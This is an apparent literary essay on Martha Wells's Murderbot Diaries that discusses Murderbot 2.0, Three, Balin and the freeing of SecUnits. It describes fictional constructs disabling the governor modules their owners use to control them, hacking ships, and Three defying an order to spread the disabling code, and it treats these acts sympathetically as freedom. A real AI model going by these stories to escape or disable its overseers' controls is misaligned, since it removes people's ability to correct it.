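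Murderbot's comments about trust in *All Systems Red* were only about SecUnits, but Balin, the disguised CombatBot, gives bots reason for the same distrust. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Fugitive Telemetry*, Balin had come to Preservation 43.7 years earlier, posing as a refugee. Another company took over the one that sent it, and its combat function lay dormant until the mining company BreharWallHan obtained the command codes. BreharWallHan used it to attack a network that was helping people escape from contract labour. Although the station's bots had lived beside Balin for decades, a stranger with the right codes could still turn it into a killer.

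The other bots side with Murderbot once they learn from the feed what Balin is, rather than withdrawing from one another. A cargo bot called JollyBaby puts its huge hand between the two fighters. Murderbot, the SecUnit they are shielding, is a newcomer whom many of the station's humans distrust.

All of Miki's friends were humans on one research team until it met Murderbot, which lied about its own name. If Abene had died on Milu, Miki would have had no community of its own to turn to. The Preservation bots are not fully equal to humans, because the law gives them guardians, but they have each other and their safety doesn't depend on one person's kindness.

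### Back to Mensah

After the fight on the shuttle, Murderbot lets Abene's team believe it has died too. It leaves in an evacuation suit without talking to them about Miki. It has the evidence it came for. At the start of *Rogue Protocol*, it wanted Mensah to have proof against GrayCris so that she could go home to Preservation, where she would be safe and Murderbot "could stop worrying about her". Now it decides to take her the proof in person.

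The first chapters of *Exit Strategy*, which Gizmodo Australia published as an excerpt, explain that delivering the evidence in person is the most secure option. Murderbot isn't even sure it wants to see Mensah, and considers breaking into her lodgings and leaving the evidence with a note. But it is still thinking about Milu. When it lists what its pursuers may have heard, it includes that it "failed to save a human form bot". It also wishes it could delete the attack on the shuttle from its memory.

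Murderbot has also become gentler towards other machines. On the way out, it casually hacked a ship's pilot. Now it decides against redirecting the same ship, partly because station security might fire on the ship, and the ship "was doing its best". It also mentions "my friend ART" and doesn't take the word back, although it had scorned Miki for calling people friends.

Then Murderbot learns that Mensah has disappeared and works out that GrayCris must have her, so the delivery becomes a rescue. While recovering among Mensah's team near the end of *Exit Strategy*, it tells them, "I don't want to be a pet robot." Gurathin, the team member it likes least, replies that he doesn't think anyone wants that.

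## Murderbot 2.0 and Three: a copy that frees a stranger

Murderbot met ART and Miki by chance, but it helps make the next machine that matters to it. After the abduction in *Network Effect*, Murderbot and ART are searching for ART's missing crew. The contaminated colonists who raided ART have also seized a Barish-Estranza explorer ship, and ART's crew may be on board.

ART and Murderbot first write code to protect themselves from the raiders' drones. According to SuperSummary, they soon decide defence won't be enough and that they need killware, software that attacks an enemy's systems from inside. Ordinary killware can only do what its author planned for, and they know little about the enemy's system, so they need something that can adapt. ART admits it can't build this with the resources it has left.

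Murderbot can adapt, but it can't safely enter another system itself. It crashed in *Exit Strategy* when it entered the gunship's systems to fight off hostile code. In *Read the Third Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023), an excerpt from a later novel, Murderbot recalls having to rebuild its memory afterwards, which it could do only because its human neural tissue had also kept a record. It says this is why they had to code 2.0.

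Murderbot 2.0 is killware made from a copy of Murderbot's mind. It can think for itself and remembers being Murderbot, but it has no body or human tissue.

### Amena's objection

Mensah's teenage daughter, Amena, calls the copy a baby "that you and ART made together, with code", in a passage that Reactor quotes. She points out that ART and Murderbot are made of code too. The comparison is funny, but SuperSummary also finds an ethical objection in it. If the copy can think and feel, ART and Murderbot are making a person for a mission it may not survive.

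The objection should especially trouble Murderbot, which ran away from a company that treated it as expendable and is now helping to make a mind for a dangerous job.

In its defence, people's lives are at stake and nobody has a better weapon. The copy also starts with Murderbot's values and remembers why the mission matters, so it understands the risk as no baby could. But Murderbot's consent isn't quite the copy's. Murderbot agreed to a plan in which somebody else might die, and by the time the copy could object, it was already inside ART's systems with a job to do. The best evidence that 2.0 accepts the risk comes later, when it takes on further dangers that nobody asked it to face.

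Wells has treated the comparison of 2.0 to a child as a joke. In 2020, Wendell read her a list of romance conventions that ended with "secret baby", a plot in which a parent doesn't know that a child exists, and Wells laughed and said yes. Her answer doesn't show whether she thinks of 2.0 as a child, and the convention fits only loosely, since both makers know about 2.0 from the beginning. If 2.0 is a child, it has a much worse start in life than ART, which grew up in a family.

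### The mission

The copy wakes in a quarantined part of ART's systems. ART goes over the plan, and 2.0 quickly loses patience: "I'm not actually a human baby, ART, I remember the fucking directive." ART then sends 2.0 through a comm channel into the explorer.

Inside, as SuperSummary recounts, 2.0 finds dead crew members and a hostile system that has overwritten part of the ship's software. In a lounge, it also finds seven unconscious people, three of whom appear to be from ART's crew. Implants connect the captives' nervous systems to the hostile system. A SecUnit stands nearby, unable to move.

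2.0 could attack, but wrecking the ship would endanger the captives. Instead, it plants bundles of code around the explorer and asks the SecUnit for help. The SecUnit, which later calls itself Three, agrees.

The bundles go off together. Hatches close, the raiders' drones burn out, and the hostile system loses control of the implants. Three breaks into the lounge and fights its way to a shuttle with the captives. The hostile system retaliates by deleting 2.0's storage, so 2.0 jumps into the controller for the shuttle's dock, locks the raiders out and launches the shuttle. A voice on the comm orders the explorer to fire on the shuttle, but 2.0 has also tampered with the weapons, and the attempt tears open the explorer's own hull.

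2.0 could reasonably consider its work done, but the speaker on the comm has shown it footage of the original Murderbot, now a prisoner on the planet. 2.0 says, "Okay, you keep the ship. I'll take the planet," and follows the comm link down to the surface.

Murderbot, meanwhile, wakes up clamped wrist to ankle in an industrial shaft. It detaches one of its hands to get free, and is startled when its copy contacts it over the feed. 2.0 insists they go after whoever was on the comm. In an underground control room they find a human body covered in white crystals, with data connections running from it through the whole complex. SuperSummary explains that the colonists had revived an ancient control system, and the alien remnant inside it had fused with human beings. The result, which has already infected Murderbot, could infect both people and machines. Murderbot and 2.0 start a purge that destroys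 it. Murderbot escapes, but 2.0 sacrifices itself.

StephenT, a commenter on Reactor's article, thinks 2.0's death shows Murderbot how its own behaviour feels to the one who is saved. Murderbot regularly risks its life for Mensah and her friends.

### Is 2.0 still Murderbot?

At first, 2.0 seems to be a continuation of Murderbot. It narrates its own chapters, remembers Murderbot's life and is just as rude to ART. The order of the chapters strengthens this impression, because one ends with Murderbot shutting down on the planet, apparently for good, and the next opens with 2.0, for now the only Murderbot awake, taunting the hostile system.

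Murderbot and ART, however, see 2.0's death as more than the loss of some of Murderbot's recent memories, which is all it would be if 2.0 were only a continuation. While Murderbot is in isolation for decontamination, the two finish a serial together and agree that "2.0 was a person". Murderbot is still thinking about 2.0 in *System Collapse*, where it begins to say what would be different if 2.0 were still there, then redacts the end of the sentence.

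Calling 2.0 the offspring of ART and Murderbot explains why they are responsible for it and why both mourn it. SuperSummary calls ART a "reluctant co-parent". But 2.0 neither has nor needs a childhood. Within moments of waking, it objects to being treated as a baby, and when it meets Murderbot underground, it is the one pressing for a plan.

The same guide suggests that the copy has Murderbot's memories without its trauma. That is doubtful, because 2.0 remembers enough of Murderbot's worst experiences to share some of them with Three. But 2.0 lacks the human neural tissue that Wells blames for Murderbot's anxiety, so it may remember frightening events without feeling them the same way.

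2.0 is best described as a separate person with Murderbot's memories. The two differ very little when 2.0 wakes up, but from then on each does things the other doesn't know about. Their names for each other reflect this. In the message that Three carries to ART, 2.0 reports that "1.0" has been captured. The version numbers show where 2.0 came from, but they also distinguish the two machines. In a passage quoted by the Murderbot Wiki, Murderbot thinks of Three as "2.0's SecUnit 3" when they first meet, treating it as its copy's ally rather than its own.

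*System Collapse* includes another copy, which Murderbot judges differently. Murderbot and three humans are flying a shuttle into a region where a colony's terraforming engines block all communication, so ART downloads itself into a small drone on board. Once they lose contact with the ship, the drone operates on its own. It refers to the ship, Perihelion, as someone else, and one of the humans, Ratthi, asks whether this is weird. Murderbot tells the reader that the drone is still ART.

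Murderbot also notices that ART's partitions differ slightly depending on what they are doing. The drone, for example, is less likely to blow something up before asking questions, because it isn't guarding a ship full of ART's favourite humans. Such small differences in behaviour are evidently not enough to make a partition a new person.

Wells gives no rule for telling the two cases apart, but there are some likely reasons for the difference. ART routinely runs many parts of itself at once. On that same flight it is also repairing its engines, watching enemy ships and arguing with a crew member about his lunch. The drone's separation is meant to be short, and its memory is so up to date that it and Murderbot can resume their serial where they left off. Murderbot can't divide itself like this, and it estimates that it would last a few painful seconds if someone uploaded it into the whole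 of ART. 2.0 was a single copy sent away alone, and it died before anyone could find out whether it and Murderbot could become one again.

### How 2.0 frees Three

Three belongs to Barish-Estranza and was one of three SecUnits on the explorer. The raiders used the ship's control system to order all three to stand down. Even if the raiders leave Three alone, its governor module could kill it. On an orbital dock, Murderbot's party has already found a SecUnit whose governor module killed it after it lost its clients.

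According to the Murderbot Wiki, 2.0 takes pity on Three and contacts it, though killware might be expected to destroy an enemy SecUnit. 2.0 opens with a standard greeting that a SecUnit from another company should recognise and that alien contamination would be unlikely to use, then admits to being rogue and explains its mission. Three asks about the other two SecUnits. When it learns that they are dead, it pauses before giving a stock reply.

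2.0 then sends Three a collection of memories called HelpMe.file. They include documentary interviews that Murderbot gave to Dr. Bharadwaj, a member of Mensah's original survey team. Reactor quotes the end of the file, where the sender says it wants Three to know what it is and what it can do. It promises to help Three if Three helps it, and supplies the code to disable the governor module.

2.0 gives Three the code without requiring a promise first, though the offer sounds like a bargain. Three could free itself and leave 2.0 to fight alone. SuperSummary describes Three reading the file, disabling its own governor module and agreeing to help rescue the captives. TV Tropes lists an exchange in which 2.0 asks Three what it wants, and Three answers that it wants to help.

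Three's choice to switch off its governor module is not entirely free, because it is a prisoner on a ship full of enemies and 2.0 has picked the memories to win it over. Still, 2.0 is more honest with Three than Murderbot was with Miki, whom it recruited under a false name. Three knows it is dealing with a rogue, and it has some idea of what life without the module is like before switching it off.

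### The ComfortUnit

Murderbot had freed a construct before. In *Artificial Condition*, Tlacey, the enemy of the young researchers Murderbot is protecting, owns a ComfortUnit. According to ShadowWiki's *The Murderbot Diaries*, the ComfortUnit tells Murderbot it wants to be free and offers to help against Tlacey. Tlacey kidnaps one of the researchers and dies during the rescue. Murderbot then hacks the ComfortUnit's governor module and continues alone.

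Murderbot and the ComfortUnit do not become friends. The ComfortUnit had asked for freedom, and Murderbot had no duty to offer its company too. But the ComfortUnit has spent its life under orders, and Murderbot leaves it to work out the rest alone in a part of space where free constructs are illegal. Murderbot's own escape had been just as lonely, and at that point it may not have known what else a newly freed construct would need.

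Three's case is different largely because of what happens next. 2.0 asks it to take the captives to ART, which gives it somewhere to go and something to do. Ratthi and Amena greet Three kindly, while ART privately threatens to take it apart if it even thinks about harming the humans. Three delivers the news of Murderbot's capture, and when the humans and ART argue about what to do, it volunteers to lead a rescue.

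Murderbot is already trying to escape when Three finds it. Murderbot almost fires, then sees "ART sent me" written on Three's helmet in machine language. Three tells it, "I've never retrieved another SecUnit before. There is no protocol for this." Three was freed only recently, and it has already used its training to rescue another SecUnit.

2.0 dies before it can see any of this. At the end of the novel, Three stays aboard ART instead of returning to Barish-Estranza. It stands around in borrowed crew clothes and, in Murderbot's opinion, has no idea what to do.

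### Learning to be free

At the start of *System Collapse*, Three is guarding Karime, ART's chief negotiator, at a meeting with the colonists (*Murderbot Returns! Read the First Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells*, 2023). Murderbot is supposed to watch through the feed, tell Three what to do and stop ART from making Three more anxious.

The colonists believe Three is an awkward augmented human. In *Read the Second Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023), Murderbot tells Three to move more casually and asks whether it is running its code for walking like a human. Three is, and finds it "unexpectedly difficult". Murderbot sympathises and says it is doing fine. When Karime invites Three to sit on a cushion, Three reminds Murderbot of videos of baby animals that can't yet control their limbs. Murderbot supposes it must once have been that awkward too.

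This is a kind of friendship, though Murderbot would probably call it supervision. When Three reports that a crowd of colonists is still not hostile, Murderbot thinks that it already knows this but sends only a polite acknowledgement. Although it doesn't yet trust Three alone with humans it cares about, it trusts Three in a fight. During an attack by a contaminated farm robot, Murderbot detects another SecUnit and at first assumes, with some relief, that Three has come to rescue it again.

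The newcomer actually belongs to Barish-Estranza and still has a working governor module. It destroys the robot so clumsily that the wreckage nearly hits Murderbot. Murderbot hides what it is by groaning like an injured human and copying the movements of an actor in one of its serials. It has good reason not to make friends, since the other SecUnit might have to report it. Murderbot's first response is to criticise the stranger's work, which it admits to the reader is easier than thinking about what is really upsetting it.

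### Three on the torus

Murderbot and Three work together more closely in *Platform Decay* (2026), which takes place on the torus, the giant station where Barish-Estranza has trapped members of Mensah's family. According to SuperSummary's *Platform Decay*, part of Murderbot's mind is travelling inside Three's hardware at the start of the novel. Three causes a disturbance at a dock while this partial copy shuts down the cameras, and Murderbot's body wakes up in a cargo case elsewhere. Letting another mind use its body takes a great deal of trust from Three, a construct that a company used to control. Nobody treats the partial copy as a new person.

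Murderbot has told Three to return to the shuttle afterwards, but Three goes back into the torus and gives the governor module code to another SecUnit. When Murderbot and the family reach the port, Three reappears, confesses, and helps distract the Barish-Estranza guards so that everyone can get out.

Three ignores an order from Murderbot so that it can spread the code among SecUnits. SuperSummary describes this as Three rejecting its programming, but Three's governor module has been off since *Network Effect*. Three owes its freedom to Murderbot's copy and has learned much of what it knows from Murderbot, yet it is willing to disagree with Murderbot about what to do with that freedom.

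Its decision also causes problems. A rogue SecUnit later bursts through a crowd at a transit station and sends people running in terror while Murderbot is trying to move an old woman and several children without attracting attention. Wendell notes that Three wonders whether it and Murderbot could share the blame for departing from the plan, but Murderbot refuses.

Wells hadn't planned this role for Three. She told Byrd in 2026 that she first imagined Three almost as a friend or sidekick for Murderbot, but that this felt too much like things she had written before. She told Wendell that when she came to *Platform Decay*, having Three go back to the ship and wait seemed a waste of the character. She thinks Three is still working out what it wants.

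### Should Murderbot free the others?

Murderbot has the code that could free other SecUnits, and some readers have asked why it doesn't start a revolution. Wells told Wendell that Murderbot is "obviously not that person". Its anxiety makes it unsuited to the work, and it really wants an easy job. She told Byrd that it has little interest in activism or fixing big problems and concentrates on keeping the people it cares about safe. Three is the one that goes out and plans such things.

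This explains Murderbot's behaviour but doesn't entirely excuse it. Leading a revolution would take a certain temperament, but sending a file to one SecUnit takes very little time, and Murderbot knows better than almost anyone what other SecUnits are going through. On the other hand, a freed SecUnit without friends or a hiding place may not survive long, and one that still has to obey its owners could give Murderbot away. Murderbot does help constructs when it meets them in the right circumstances, as it did with the ComfortUnit, but it puts its humans first. Wendell recalled a moment on the torus when Murderbot signals to another SecUnit that it is escorting children and an elderly person. Wells said the signal meant "I can't help you. I have people I'm taking care of."

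Murderbot's low opinion of other SecUnits may be part of the problem. Alex Brown suggests in Reactor that other bots and constructs may have talked to Murderbot so little because it seldom talked to them. Wells told Wendell that Three, by contrast, believed the other two SecUnits on the explorer were its friends, and that Murderbot wondered what was wrong with Three. She added that nobody knows whether the other two felt the same or whether this was only how Three saw its world.

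Three's question about the other SecUnits on the explorer, asked while its governor module was still working, shows at least that its feelings were real. Wendell pointed out that Barish-Estranza's SecUnits talk to one another, while Murderbot barely spoke to the others at its old company. Murderbot may have mistaken the habits of one company's SecUnits, or just its own habits, for the nature of all SecUnits.

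The SecUnit that Three frees on the torus bounds off to explore. Wendell joked that the SecUnit had met God without knowing it when it traded code with Murderbot. Wells thought it would at least have realised that Three was telling the truth and that there were others like itself.
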